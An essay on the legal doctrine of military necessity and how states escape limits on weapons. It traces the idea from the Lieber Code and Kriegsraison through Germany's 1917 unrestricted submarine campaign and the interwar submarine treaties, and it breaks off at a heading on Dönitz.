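# Military necessity and limits on weapons technology, from submarines to frontier AI

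## What military necessity means and how it defeats a limit

Military necessity is the legal principle that permits a state at war to take the measures it needs to win, provided the law of war does not forbid them. The law of war, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law, is the body of treaties and custom that governs how armed forces fight. Governments and armed forces also use the idea of military necessity more loosely, to argue that a limit on a weapon must give way because survival or victory requires it. They have argued this about submarines, aerial bombing, poison gas, the hydrogen bomb and cyber operations. People now make the same kind of argument about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, when they claim that the United States or China cannot risk slowing down while the other keeps going.

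*Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law* (Luban, 2013) distinguishes two functions of necessity, which prohibits gratuitous violence but also licenses whatever victory requires. Medieval writers on just war held both ideas, and the theologian Francisco Suárez argued that a permissible end makes the necessary means permissible too.

### The Lieber Code and the St Petersburg Declaration

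Abraham Lincoln's government was the first to issue an official code of the laws of war. During the American Civil War the Union army grew from about 13,000 professionals to a million men, and thousands of its new officers did not know the customs of war. Francis Lieber, a Prussian-born professor at Columbia who had served in the Waterloo campaign, drafted rules for them. The War Department issued the rules in April 1863 as the *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States*, usually called the Lieber Code. Article 14 defines militarily necessary measures as those that are "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and also lawful under the law and usages of war.

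In the articles that follow, necessity allows killing armed enemies, destroying property and withholding food, but not cruelty, torture to extract confessions, or poison. A reader could find a broader licence in Article 5, on martial law, where Lieber wrote that saving the country "is paramount to all other considerations".

Carnahan (1998), in *Lincoln, Lieber and the Laws of War*, argues that the definition restrained armies more than earlier law had. As late as 1814 the US Chief Justice, John Marshall, stated that war gave a sovereign the full right to take enemy persons and property wherever it found them, whether or not this served any military purpose. Lieber made military need a condition of that right. Carnahan also traces the word "indispensable" to a proclamation of May 1862, in which Lincoln reserved to himself the question of whether freeing the slaves might become "a necessity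 indispensable to the maintenance of the government". On this reading, Lieber made his definition wide enough to cover emancipation. The Confederate Secretary of War, James Seddon, saw the definition only as a licence, and complained that Union officers' atrocities would find "an apology and defense" in the code.

Five years later an international military commission met in Russia and applied the idea to a particular weapon, which led to the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, or St Petersburg Declaration, of 1868. According to the Declaration, the only legitimate object in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and disabling men is enough for that. Weapons that uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, go beyond that object and so offend against humanity. The signatories therefore gave up explosive or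 incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes.

The 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration set out to settle, in technical terms, when military needs "ought to yield to the requirements of humanity". Luban reads this as placing necessity outside the law, as the point where humanity has to stop. The wording seems to suggest the opposite, since necessity yields. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *140th Anniversary of the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration* (2008) emphasizes this and contrasts it with the modern habit of looking for a balance between necessity and humanity.

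How much did the ban cost anyone, though? By the ICRC's account no army had yet used the weapon on a battlefield. The legal scholars Chris af Jochnick and Roger Normand have called it unreliable and already obsolete. Either way the signatories gave up little, and they protected themselves further with a participation clause, a treaty term that releases every party once a state outside the treaty joins the war. No signatory would have to fight a coalition in which one enemy could still use the banned bullets. (*Centenary of the Declaration of St. Petersburg* leaves open the possibility that custom has since cancelled the clause.)

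### Kriegsraison and its rejection

Some writers in late nineteenth-century Germany took the licence much further with the doctrine of Kriegsraison, named after the maxim *Kriegsraison geht vor Kriegsmanier* ("the necessities of war override the rules of war"). As Hayashi (2017) explains in *Military necessity*, believers in Kriegsraison thought that if a rule contained no exception for necessity, this showed only that its drafters expected obedience to be ordinarily compatible with winning. When it wasn't, they believed the rule lost its force.

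According to Schmitt (2010), in *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law*, defenders of Kriegsraison reserved it for extreme situations, where breaking the laws of war was the only escape from severe danger or where obeying them might put the aims of the war at risk. The second condition is broad, and the army that invokes it also judges whether it is met. The American scholar Percy Bordwell predicted in 1908 that a liberal reading of the doctrine would soon override the laws of war. Elihu Root, a former US Secretary of State, told the American Society of International Law in 1921 that the choice was between abandoning Kriegsraison for good and accepting "a world without law".

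By Hayashi's account, the doctrine kept its influence among German officers and lawyers after Root's speech, until the end of the Second World War. Judges then considered it, most famously when the United States Military Tribunal at Nuremberg decided *In re List and Others* (1948), known as the Hostage Case. The defendants were German generals who had, among other things, ordered the killing of civilians in occupied territory as reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts taken to make an enemy stop its own breach of the law. The generals pleaded military necessity. The judges answered, "Military necessity or expediency do not justify a violation of positive rules."

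The judgment clearly rejected Kriegsraison, but it was generous to armies in two respects. First, it defined necessity as permitting, subject to the laws of war, any amount and kind of force that will make the enemy submit "with the least possible expenditure of time, life, and money". Luban calls this only half a break with the old doctrine, because it counts anything that saves a day or a dollar as necessary. Under this definition, an air force could choose unguided bombs over precise ones because they are cheaper.

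The other concerns Finnmark, in northern Norway, which German forces devastated during their retreat in 1944. The Hague Regulations, the main treaty rules on land warfare, allow such destruction only where the necessities of war imperatively demand it. The tribunal found evidence that no necessity had existed, but it declined to convict on that charge because the accused general had honestly believed the destruction was necessary. So an army could no longer use necessity to override a rule, but it could still gain wide latitude where the rule itself made an exception for necessity.

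### Necessity that the drafters have already weighed

The modern position follows from the Hostage Case. States considered military needs when they agreed on a rule, so a commander cannot cite those needs as a reason to break it. Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, quotes a draft Pentagon manual, according to which governments weighed necessity when they wrote each prohibition and again when they ratified each treaty. Necessity excuses departing from a rule only where its text allows it. For instance, the 1954 convention on cultural property lets an army waive some protections where necessity imperatively requires it. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions has no such exception to its ban on making civilians the object of attack.

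Even where a rule allows an exception for military necessity, Hayashi finds four conditions on its use. The army must act primarily for a specific military purpose, the measure must be required for that purpose, and both the purpose and the measure must otherwise comply with the law. A measure is required only if it is the least harmful of the relevant measures reasonably available and its harm is not out of proportion to the gain.

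Hayashi also disputes the usual explanation of why necessity pleas fail. Schmitt treats every rule as a compromise between the opposing forces of necessity and humanity, and concludes that neither can be invoked to reopen the compromise. In *Military Necessity as Normative Indifference* (2013), Hayashi replies that necessity only permits conduct and never requires it. An army may find it useful to intern its prisoners of war, but the law leaves it free to intern or release them because the law is indifferent to who wins. An army that acts humanely instead therefore gives up an option and breaches no duty. A rule without exceptions removes the option, so necessity can no longer be pleaded against the rule. A plea of humanity might survive in the rare case where a rule orders one thing and humanity demands the opposite.

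If this is right, "necessity leaves us no choice" poorly describes what necessity does in law. A minister responsible for public safety may well feel bound to act, but that duty has to come from politics or morality.

Hayashi applies the same reasoning to the opposite view, that a militarily pointless act is unlawful even when no rule forbids it. Hayashi (2010), in *Contextualizing Military Necessity*, calls this view "counter-Kriegsräson" and rejects it, arguing that the drafters have already dealt with necessity in both directions. This conflicts with Carnahan's view that Lieber's great contribution was a general principle that limits violence where no other rule does. Schmitt once held a view close to Carnahan's but says he has changed his mind.

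### Why the lawyers still disagree

Luban thinks disputes like this will continue because military lawyers start from the fact of war and humanitarian lawyers start from human dignity. Military lawyers reject any reading of the law that guarantees one side's defeat, assume that states left gaps in treaties on purpose, and think commanders deserve latitude for decisions made in confusion. Humanitarian lawyers read treaties so as to fill gaps in the protection of civilians, and they distrust deference to commanders, who have every reason to shade the truth.

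One of his examples is the prosecution of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. In 2011 an international trial court found that Gotovina's artillery had taken an excessive risk by firing twelve shells, from about 25 kilometres away, at an apartment block where the enemy leader was thought to be. Military lawyers were outraged that judges would second-guess a field decision, while humanitarian lawyers thought the judges were doing their job. The appeal court reversed the conviction in 2012, mainly because of the trial court's assumptions about how accurate artillery is.

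Luban proposes making harm to civilians part of the meaning of necessity. He takes the idea from a 2004 ruling of the Israeli Supreme Court on the route of the separation barrier. The court accepted the army's judgment that its preferred route over one hill gave more security than the alternative, but rejected the route because the extra security was small compared with the extra injury to the people living there. On this "marginal" view, a measure's military value is its gain over the next-best option. The legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi objects that such weighing has no firm basis for counting the army's security and the villagers' losses while leaving out the justice of the occupation. Hayashi complains that Luban conflates necessity and proportionality. But Hayashi's own test for express exceptions also includes whether less harmful alternatives exist, so in those cases the two views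 seem to differ little in practice.

### Six ways around a limit

Lawyers have mostly asked when necessity excuses a breach, but a government that wants to escape a limit has other options, several of which involve no breach.

1. Refusal. The state never accepts the rule. Since states make international law by consent, a government that stays out of a treaty is generally free of it, unless the rule has also become custom. Some states held out for a time against the ban on expanding "dum-dum" bullets, insisting on their right to use them against "savages".
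2. Exception. Negotiators write the military need into the text, as they did in the Hague rule on destroying property. A participation clause works in a similar way, except that the trigger is who joins the war.
3. Reinterpretation. The text stays and its meaning shrinks. The 1977 Protocol requires "feasible" precautions to spare civilians, and Luban warns that under the Hostage Case definition an army could call any precaution infeasible if it costs a little extra money or time.
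4. Reprisal. The state breaks the rule and blames the enemy for breaking it first. Lieber accepted retaliation as a last resort, after careful inquiry and never for revenge. The argument is open to everyone: Time reported that a doctrine of "rightful reprisals", popular in Allied countries during the First World War, later became the basis of a five-volume German defence of Germany's own methods.
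5. Open breach. The state admits that the rule applies and breaks it, pleading the gravity of the danger. The philosopher Michael Walzer's "supreme emergency", an imminent threat so grave that it may excuse breaking the rules of war, is a moral version of this argument. The law between states has a separate plea of necessity, a defence for breaching a duty to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril.
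6. Withdrawal. The state leaves the treaty, usually after giving notice. Schmitt regards some movement of this kind as normal, since states strike their bargains under particular circumstances and reconsider them when circumstances change.

### Limits on use and limits on development

The St Petersburg signatories promised not to fire a certain projectile at one another, but not to stop making it. Their promise was a use limit, a rule on how a weapon may be used. A development limit is a rule against building or possessing a technology, or on the pace at which it is built. The difference matters because the legal doctrine of necessity grew up almost entirely around use.

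Lieber's definition assumes a war with ends to secure, and Hayashi's four conditions assume a particular measure with a particular military purpose. A government resisting a development limit in peacetime has neither. It usually makes a race-necessity claim instead, arguing that a state must not limit a technology because a rival would then get ahead. Unless the government has already signed an agreement, it can refuse the limit without a legal excuse or legal consequences.

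The forecast is also harder to check. A commander who shells a town is predicting something hours or weeks away, but a government that declines to limit a technology is predicting what its rival will build, how soon, how much it will matter, and whether the rival would have accepted a mutual limit. If the government goes ahead without asking, it never learns whether the rival would have accepted.

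M. W. Royse took a sceptical view in 1928, concluding from the Hague peace conferences that the more effective a weapon is, the less states tend to restrict it. Jochnick and Normand say something similar about the three weapons that the 1899 conference banned, all of them of "dubious military value". Hayashi agrees that declining usefulness makes a ban easier, but thinks these writers overstate the case. Poison gas can be effective against the right target in the right dose, and states prohibited it anyway. One counterexample doesn't refute a tendency, but it does show that a weapon's usefulness doesn't settle whether states can limit it.

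So each claim needs examining on its own facts, and four questions do most of the work.

A claim of military necessity can be tested by asking what the government forecast, what alternatives existed, and how the rival responded. Walzer observed that the Hostage Case definition is really about "probability and risk", and a claim about probability can turn out right or wrong. Under the Israeli court's method, which applies well beyond fences, a measure is not necessary if a slightly less effective option would have done far less damage. Lieber warned that careless retaliation carries both sides "farther and farther from the mitigating rules of regular war", and an advantage that the enemy copies within months may be worth very little.

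The text of a treaty is a poor guide to how much of a limit remains after a claim of military necessity. The Finnmark ruling left the wording of the Hague rule on destroying property unchanged, but it made a conviction under that rule harder to get.

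## Germany's submarine decision of 1917

In January 1917 the German government decided to sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, including neutral ships. Its leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war against them, but they went ahead because the navy had calculated that Britain would have to ask for peace within five months. The navy's calculation and the objections ministers raised before the decision both survive, so historians can see which parts of the forecast were wrong and who had noticed.

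### The cruiser rules and the submarine

Germany was abandoning a limit on how weapons are used, the customary rules for war at sea usually called the cruiser rules. They required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or fled. Unrestricted submarine warfare means sinking merchant ships without warning, in disregard of these rules.

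As Gay explains in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, a collection of documents on the decision, the stop-and-search rules suited surface warships, which had armour and could search a ship in relative safety. A submarine relied on staying unseen. If it surfaced to hail a freighter, it could be rammed or fired on. Britain increased the danger by arming merchant ships and sending out Q-ships, armed vessels disguised as traders. Divernet's *List of Shipwrecks in 1917 World War 1* describes how the crew of one Q-ship, the *Penshurst*, pretended to abandon ship to lure in the submarine *UB37*, whose captain was following the stop-and-search procedure. The Q-ship's first shot hit the conning tower, and none of the submarine's crew survived.

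American naval planners came to accept that guns on merchant ships discouraged submarines from searching them once they were fighting the submarines themselves. *Cruiser Submarines* (1918), a memorandum of the United States Naval Forces Operating in European Waters, predicted that Germany would not go back to searching ships, because so many merchant ships now carried guns.

Submarines were still useful under the cruiser rules. In April 1916 Admiral Eduard von Capelle, the head of the German Navy Office, told his colleagues that returning to the rules would not severely harm the campaign, because surfaced boats were already sinking the great majority of ships with their guns.

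### The British blockade and the first campaign

The German case began with the blockade. Britain closed the exits from the North Sea, declared all of it a war zone in November 1914, and held up food as well as munitions, even in neutral ships. Under the established law, neutral ships could sail to any port that an enemy was not actively blockading. German diplomats also appealed to the Declaration of London, a 1909 code of naval warfare, but this argument was weaker because Britain had never ratified it. In *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, the historian Holger Herwig reports that Germany's Health Office attributed 730,000 deaths to the blockade, and that the historian Jay Winter thinks it amounted to a war crime.

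On 4 February 1915 Germany answered by declaring the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone, where its submarines would destroy enemy merchant ships from 18 February. Captains had orders to spare neutral ships, but the announcement warned that some might be attacked by mistake because the British government had told its ships to fly neutral flags. Germany defended the campaign as a reprisal. Its diplomats added that neutral governments had let Britain use its vital interests as an excuse for breaking the law, and so should let Germany do the same.

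The American government replied that a state that could not retaliate without harming neutrals should stop retaliating. That is a good objection, since this reprisal drowned passengers from countries that had not broken the law. The Germans also had a fair complaint, because Washington protested far more gently to London than to Berlin.

There were also two attempts at a mutual limit, according to the memoirs of Karl Helfferich, then Germany's treasury secretary and later its vice-chancellor, which Gay reprints. In February 1915 the United States proposed that submarines should only stop and search merchant ships, that merchant ships should stop using neutral flags, and that Britain should let food through to German civilians. Germany accepted this as a basis and asked for raw materials as well. Britain refused, saying that Germany had not fully accepted a further clause about mines. In January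 1916 Robert Lansing, the US Secretary of State, suggested that submarines should obey the cruiser rules and merchant ships should carry no guns. Britain rejected this too. Helfferich was not a neutral witness, but there was some evidence for the claim that the enemy would not accept a mutual limit.

Meanwhile the submarines kept killing Americans. On 7 May 1915 one of them torpedoed the British liner *Lusitania*, and more than a hundred Americans died. Germany then ordered its captains to spare liners unless they resisted or tried to escape. In August a captain sank the liner *Arabic* without warning, believing it was about to ram him, and Germany promised Washington not to sink liners without warning again. In March 1916 a submarine torpedoed the *Sussex*, an unarmed Channel steamer, and President Woodrow Wilson threatened to break off diplomatic relations.

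Germany gave way on 4 May 1916 and promised, in the *Sussex* pledge, that its submarines would follow the cruiser rules even inside the war zone. It reserved full freedom of decision if the United States failed to make Britain obey the law too. Wilson answered that German respect for American rights could not depend on what another government did. Each side could therefore claim later that it had never agreed to the other's version of the pledge.

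At first the navy nearly stopped attacking trade around Britain, and sinkings fell from 225,000 tons in April to 101,000 in June. In October the navy resumed these attacks under the cruiser rules. By December its submarines were sinking 416,000 tons a month.

### Holtzendorff's calculation

On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the Admiralty Staff, sent the army's commander, Paul von Hindenburg, a memorandum asking for unrestricted submarine warfare by 1 February. According to Herwig, Holtzendorff had spent sixteen months on the study, with help from bankers, grain merchants and an economics professor.

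Holtzendorff (1916) estimated the British merchant fleet at about 20 million tons. He subtracted 8.6 million for military use, 2 million lent to allies, 1 million under repair and half a million in the coastal trade, which left at most 8 million. Port statistics suggested a lower figure, 6.75 million. To this he added 900,000 tons of other Allied ships and perhaps 3 million tons of neutral ships, and concluded that about 10.75 million tons kept Britain supplied.

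Holtzendorff expected that, without the cruiser rules, submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months. He expected fear to keep at least two fifths of the neutral ships, about 1.2 million tons, from sailing to Britain. The total, 4.2 million tons, is 39 per cent of the 10.75 million tons of British traffic. (In a second translation, *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (Holtzendorff, 1916), traffic falls *to* 39 per cent, but the figures only fit a fall *by* 39 per cent.) If the submarines kept obeying the rules, he expected them to sink 400,000 tons a month and British traffic to fall by only about 18 per cent.

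So Holtzendorff did compare his proposal with the next-best option, as the "marginal" view of necessity requires. By his figures, breaking the rules would deprive Britain of an extra 2.2 million tons of shipping, and more than half of that would be ships whose owners were too frightened to send them.

Germany had to win before the new harvest in August. Crops had failed across much of the world in 1916, and Holtzendorff expected North America to have almost no wheat to spare from February. Britain would have to fetch grain from Argentina, India and Australia, and the longer voyages would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping.

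Holtzendorff's letter contains no calculation showing that a 39 per cent loss would force Britain to surrender. He judged that Britain could not bear such a loss because it lacked the officials and public discipline to ration food, and because panic would spread. He wanted to avoid war with the United States if possible, but he assessed what the Americans could add if war came. He thought they would gain few ships, since he had arranged for the sabotage of the German vessels sheltering in American ports. He also expected that their troops would have no transport and that their money could not replace lost shipping.

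Holtzendorff mentioned the blockade only in passing, as the reason Germans had already learned to ration. He was proposing a way to win the war, whereas a reprisal is supposed to end when the enemy stops breaking the law.

### The objections and the Pless conference

Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had heard the navy promise quick success before. By his account, its leaders told the Kaiser in early 1915 that Britain would give in after six weeks. In 1916 they promised success within six months, but Bethmann persuaded the Kaiser to refuse, mainly because Germany had too few submarines.

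In October 1916 Helfferich put his own objections to a committee of the Reichstag, the German parliament. He admitted that the bad harvest had improved the odds. But he said Britain could take back ships from military use and impose restrictions on itself, as Germany had done. He also thought the Americans could send an army, since the Allies were supplying 400,000 men or more by sea at Salonika, in Greece, despite the German submarines in the Mediterranean. If the gamble failed, he said, Germany would be "lost for centuries".

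He had little effect on the Centre Party, which held the balance in the Reichstag. On 7 October the party declared that the chancellor should be guided by the army command and could count on parliament's support if the command wanted unrestricted submarine warfare. Hindenburg and his deputy Erich Ludendorff, the most popular men in Germany, now led the command.

On 8 January 1917 the military leaders met at Pless, the headquarters in Silesia, and agreed to go ahead with the submarine campaign and to replace Bethmann if he refused. Bethmann arrived the next morning to find the Kaiser already persuaded. Helfferich had spent the night reviewing the navy's 37-page memorandum and telegraphed a critique. He argued that nobody could show what percentage loss would make Britain give up, and that if the United States joined the war, it would treat British hunger as its own problem. If Americans ate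 a tenth less grain, they would free 1.7 million tons, about three months of British supply, so the campaign might even leave Britain better fed.

At the conference that evening Bethmann said that nobody could prove the campaign would succeed or that it would fail, and that he rated American help to the Allies more highly than the generals did. But the Allies had just rejected a German peace offer and he had no other peace plan to propose, so he would not advise the Kaiser to overrule his military advisers. The meeting lasted about half an hour. Bethmann stayed in office because he thought his resignation would change nothing and would alarm Germany's allies.

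### Forecast and outcome

Germany announced the campaign on 31 January, one day before it began. Wilson broke off relations on 3 February, and the United States declared war on 6 April. The website Weapons and Warfare gives the following monthly tonnage lost for the first half of 1917. The figures cover British, Allied and neutral ships together, as Lowrey (2007) notes in *British merchant shipping losses 1917*.

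| Month of 1917 | Tons sunk | Total since 1 February | Holtzendorff's forecast total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 328,391 | (before the campaign) | |
| February | 520,412 | 520,412 | 600,000 |
| March | 564,497 | 1,084,909 | 1,200,000 |
| April | 860,334 | 1,945,243 | 1,800,000 |
| May | 616,316 | 2,561,559 | 2,400,000 |
| June | 696,725 | 3,258,284 | 3,000,000 |

Counts differ somewhat (Herwig puts April's total at 841,118 tons), but by any of them the navy roughly kept its promise about sinkings. It was also right that American troops would arrive slowly, with only about 225,000 in France by the end of the year.

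For a time the campaign seemed to be working. In April John Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told the American admiral William Sims that he could see no solution. But Britain did not ask for peace in August, and the sinkings never reached the April level again.

One reason was the convoy, a group of merchant ships sailing together behind a screen of escorts. The British government introduced convoys over the Royal Navy's objections, and they were not fully operating until the summer. Only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy were lost. Holtzendorff's staff had dismissed the idea, predicting that convoys would give submarines a crowd of easy targets. Convoys also arrived at predictable times, which helped ports and railways work more efficiently.

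The other reason was that Britain changed what it ate, grew and carried. The details come from Herwig. Bakers mixed other flours with wheat flour to make "war bread", which saved about thirteen weeks' consumption of wheat flour in 1917–18. Officials gained the power to make farmers plough up grassland, and used it on about a million acres in 1917 and a similar area in 1918. The government brought in mild rationing and subsidised basic foods. By the end of the war civilians were probably eating more calories per head than in 1914. The coal mines did not run out of timber for pit props, because Britain gave the props top priority, postponed house building and sent the wood this saved to the mines.

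The submarine campaign frightened the neutrals at first, but the fear did not last. Greenwood (2021), in *A Strategic Analysis of Germany's 1917 Unrestricted Submarine Warfare Campaign*, reports that fewer than 300 ships entered British ports in February and March 1917, against 1,149 in the same months of 1916. (These numbers are too small for all British traffic and probably refer to neutral ships.) But London controlled the insurance market and used it to keep ships sailing to Britain, while trade that had reached Germany through neutral countries declined. Germany soon had to sign agreements that let its neutral neighbours keep trading with Britain.

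### Which errors could Germany have caught?

After the war a committee of the new German parliament investigated the decision. Its majority report, which Gay reprints, criticises the choice of experts. The navy had consulted mostly known supporters of the campaign and nobody from the shipping trade. Two detailed warnings by officials who knew America well reached only a small circle in government. Franz von Papen, the former military attaché in Washington, had told the army's previous chief that Germany would lose the war if the United States joined it. An army press officer stopped Papen from briefing newspapers about American resources.

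Several of the mistakes were visible in ordinary statistics. The navy treated the American wheat crop of 1916, about 640 million bushels, as normal, though the three previous crops had averaged about 900 million. It also overlooked 179 million bushels left over from 1915, which Helfferich had raised in October. In arriving at 10.75 million tons, the navy treated all shipping as interchangeable, but Britain could cancel other cargoes and carry grain first. Herwig points out that Britain needed about four shiploads of grain a day. Germany's leaders should also have doubted that a blockade would make an industrial country collapse within months, since Germany had by then endured one for more than two years.

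It seems unfair to expect German admirals to have foreseen that convoys would work. The Salonika supply line provided some evidence that escorts were effective, but even the Royal Navy resisted convoys while it was losing ships at a disastrous rate.

The worst omission was probably that nobody examined what would happen if Britain was still fighting in the autumn. Holtzendorff dismissed American help because he assumed the war would be over before it arrived. Once the deadline passed, Germany could no longer discount that help. Almost half of the 962,000 American soldiers the US Navy escorted to France sailed in eighteen large German ships that the American government had seized.

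Greenwood, writing at the US Naval War College, makes the best case for the decision. He argues that Germany was exhausted and that its submarines would have needed at least two more years to defeat Britain under the cruiser rules. He thinks the campaign would have succeeded if American destroyers had not arrived to escort the convoys, because the Royal Navy was keeping half of its destroyers with the main battle fleet. If he is right about the American destroyers, though, this counts against the decision, because the campaign brought them into the war.

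The parliamentary majority concluded that Wilson's mediation had offered a real chance of peace talks, and that the submarine decision destroyed it. Helfferich, who had opposed the decision, disagreed, arguing that only a broken Germany could accept the Allies' terms. Germany could also have waited. The Allies were running short of money, and in November 1916 the US Federal Reserve had publicly warned American banks against lending them more. Greenwood reports that the historian David Stevenson believes America would have stayed out of the war without the campaign, and that Britain and France, bankrupt and demoralised, would have had to accept very unfavourable terms.

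Holtzendorff insisted that he could not guarantee success if the campaign began after 1 February. Helfferich answered in his telegram that British grain stocks always ran down in January and February, so a delay of a few weeks would make the campaign more damaging. The tsar abdicated in March, six weeks after the campaign began. Ludendorff later hinted that he would have voted differently at Pless if Chancellor Bethmann had suggested that an enemy might collapse. Bethmann replied that both of them had known a Russian revolution was possible but not when it would come.

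## Submarine rules between the wars and in the Second World War

After the First World War the naval powers tried to prevent a repeat of the German submarine campaign. Britain proposed abolishing submarines. When that failed, the powers wrote the cruiser rules into treaties, and by the late 1930s Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Germany and the United States had accepted them. But by the end of 1941 Germany, Japan and the United States were sinking merchant ships without warning.

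### The Washington Conference

The attempt to limit submarine development came at the naval conference held in Washington from November 1921 to February 1922. According to Douglas, in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, Lord Lee, the head of the British Admiralty, offered to scrap all 80,000 tons of Britain's submarines if the other powers scrapped theirs. He argued that submarines were really useful only for destroying trade. Britain depended on seaborne trade and had the most battleships to lose, so the other delegations doubted that its motives were purely humane.

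France led the opposition to abolishing submarines. It had just agreed to a battleship allowance one third the size of Britain's, and its delegate Albert Sarraut called the submarine a defensive weapon for countries that lacked battleships. He said the war gave reason to condemn Germany but not the submarine. Italy, Japan and the United States also opposed abolition, although the United States had favoured it at the Paris peace conference three years earlier. American planners now thought Japan was the most likely enemy and wanted submarines to defend American islands in the Pacific. To argue for keeping submarines, the American delegation read out a report promising that the United States would never wage unlimited submarine warfare.

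The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, then proposed a cap of 60,000 tons of submarines each for Britain and the United States, with the other three powers staying at their existing tonnage. France had about 31,000 tons and insisted on 90,000, claiming it needed submarines because Britain had battleships. Britain replied that it would need destroyers to hunt France's submarines and would accept no limit on such smaller warships. The conference did not cap the total tonnage of submarines or destroyers.

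The remaining option was to limit how submarines were used. Elihu Root, the critic of Kriegsraison, drafted resolutions that bound submarines to the cruiser rules and required any commander who could not follow them to let the merchant ship go. The Spectator (1922) reported that the five powers went further, conceding that submarines could not be used against trade without breaking the law and agreeing not to use them that way. Commanders who broke the rules were to face trial as pirates. Four of the powers ratified the resulting treaty, but France refused, so it never took effect.

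American admirals expected little of the treaty. William Pratt, who had helped design the American proposals, wrote that it "is made to be broken". William Sims predicted that a nation facing defeat would use the submarine to save itself, whatever the public thought.

### What the London rules required

Another conference met in London in 1930. This time the United States supported abolishing submarines, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025), but the conference again settled for limiting their use, in Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty. In November 1936, shortly before the treaty's limits on warships expired, the signatories reaffirmed the article in a separate document, the London Protocol, and invited every other state to join, which Germany did.

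Article 22 binds submarines to the cruiser rules and makes those rules more precise. A warship must get everyone aboard a merchant ship to a place of safety before sinking or even disabling it. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the weather is good enough and land or another ship is close enough. The only exceptions are for a ship that persistently refuses to stop when summoned and one that actively resists a search. The drafters dropped the piracy clause and the promise not to use submarines against trade.

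The rules also failed to define a merchant ship, which caused the most trouble. Guns on merchant ships had already made searches dangerous in the First World War. Now a freighter with only a radio could report the submarine's position and bring aircraft or destroyers down on it while its crew were still searching the cargo. The rules made no exception for either guns or radios. The historian and American submarine officer Joel Holwitt, whose *Execute Against Japan* (2009) is a study of the American decision to abandon the rules, thinks that the failure to ban armed merchant ships made cruiser warfare impossible. American submarine doctrine from April 1939 similarly stated that commanders could not work under the treaty without undue risk.

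The rules had one success. In August 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, Mussolini secretly sent submarines, surface warships and aircraft to cut off supplies to the Spanish Republic, and within a month they had sunk twelve ships. Nine states then met at Nyon in Switzerland, cited the 1936 Protocol and authorised British and French patrols to destroy any submarine that attacked merchant ships in breach of it. Frank (2013) reports that the indiscriminate attacks ended, though Mussolini had already called off his forces when he saw the conference coming. Italy gave up little by stopping, because it was intervening in another country's war.

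### Germany's stepwise orders

German submarines began the Second World War under orders to obey the rules, but on 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, the submarine *U-30* torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. Its captain had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed naval auxiliary. Germany denied responsibility and later accused Winston Churchill of sinking the ship. Hitler, who still hoped to come to terms with Britain, forbade further attacks on passenger liners.

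The navy then loosened the rules a little at a time, a pattern the political scientist Jeffrey Legro traces to the navy's culture. In October 1939 it allowed captains to attack enemy merchant ships without warning. In November the government told neutral countries that it could no longer guarantee the safety of their ships around Britain. In January 1940 captains received permission to sink almost any ship near the enemy coast, as long as they did so where Germany could pretend the ship had struck a mine. Germany did not openly declare a total blockade until August 1940.

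Germany could cite British orders in defence of each of these steps. Under a 1938 handbook, the Admiralty armed merchant ships and instructed them to radio the position of any submarine they saw. On 1 October 1939 it announced that it had told them to ram submarines if they could. The two governments had had largely the same dispute in 1915, and both could have foreseen this one.

### The American order of 7 December 1941

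Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor just before eight in the morning, Hawaiian time. About four and a half hours later Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, sent his commanders the order "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". Holwitt shows that the order came from a plan more than a year in the making and was not simply retaliation for the attack.

He describes the sequence in a chapter of the same 2013 volume. American plans for a war with Japan had always relied on cutting off its imports, but they assumed surface ships would do it under the cruiser rules, after the fleet had won control of the western Pacific. In November 1940 Stark concluded that if the United States also had to fight Germany, it should defeat Germany first and only hold Japan back, mainly by attacking its economy. He did not have enough surface ships for that. Submarines could reach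 Japan's trade routes, but only if they stayed hidden.

In January 1941 Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the small American fleet in Asia, asked how much freedom he would have and said that raids on shipping could achieve a great deal if his submarines could wage "unrestricted" war. Stark answered that the legal question was unlikely to arise, since Japan's navy would probably control all the shipping within Hart's reach. The Naval War College then recommended declaring war zones in place of a formal blockade. By September Stark's chief planner wrote that the navy would establish such zones as soon as war broke out. On 27 November, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Stark told Hart that he would receive the authority when war began.

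Japan had sunk an unarmed American merchant ship, the *Cynthia Olson*, within minutes of the first bombs on Pearl Harbor. The sinking would have supported a claim of reprisal, but officials in Washington probably did not know about it, and the order did not depend on it. Holwitt is troubled that naval officers made the decision with almost no involvement from civilian leaders and against the public position of the president and the State Department.

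The US Navy also never changed its own rules. Its legal instructions still contained Article 22 when it reissued them in April 1944, after more than two years of unrestricted submarine warfare. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol had carried a letter authorising such warfare, which the instructions forbade.

This left captains to decide the limits for themselves. After sinking three small fishing boats in three days, Slade Cutter asked his admiral whether he had to keep sinking them, and the admiral told him to let his conscience be his guide. Cutter stopped, but other captains did not. In January 1943 Dudley Morton, the force's most admired commander, ordered his crew to fire on the survivors of a troop transport, reasoning that every soldier who got ashore could kill an American. Most of the dead turned out to be Indian prisoners of war. The navy never reprimanded him.

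### The judgment on Dönitz

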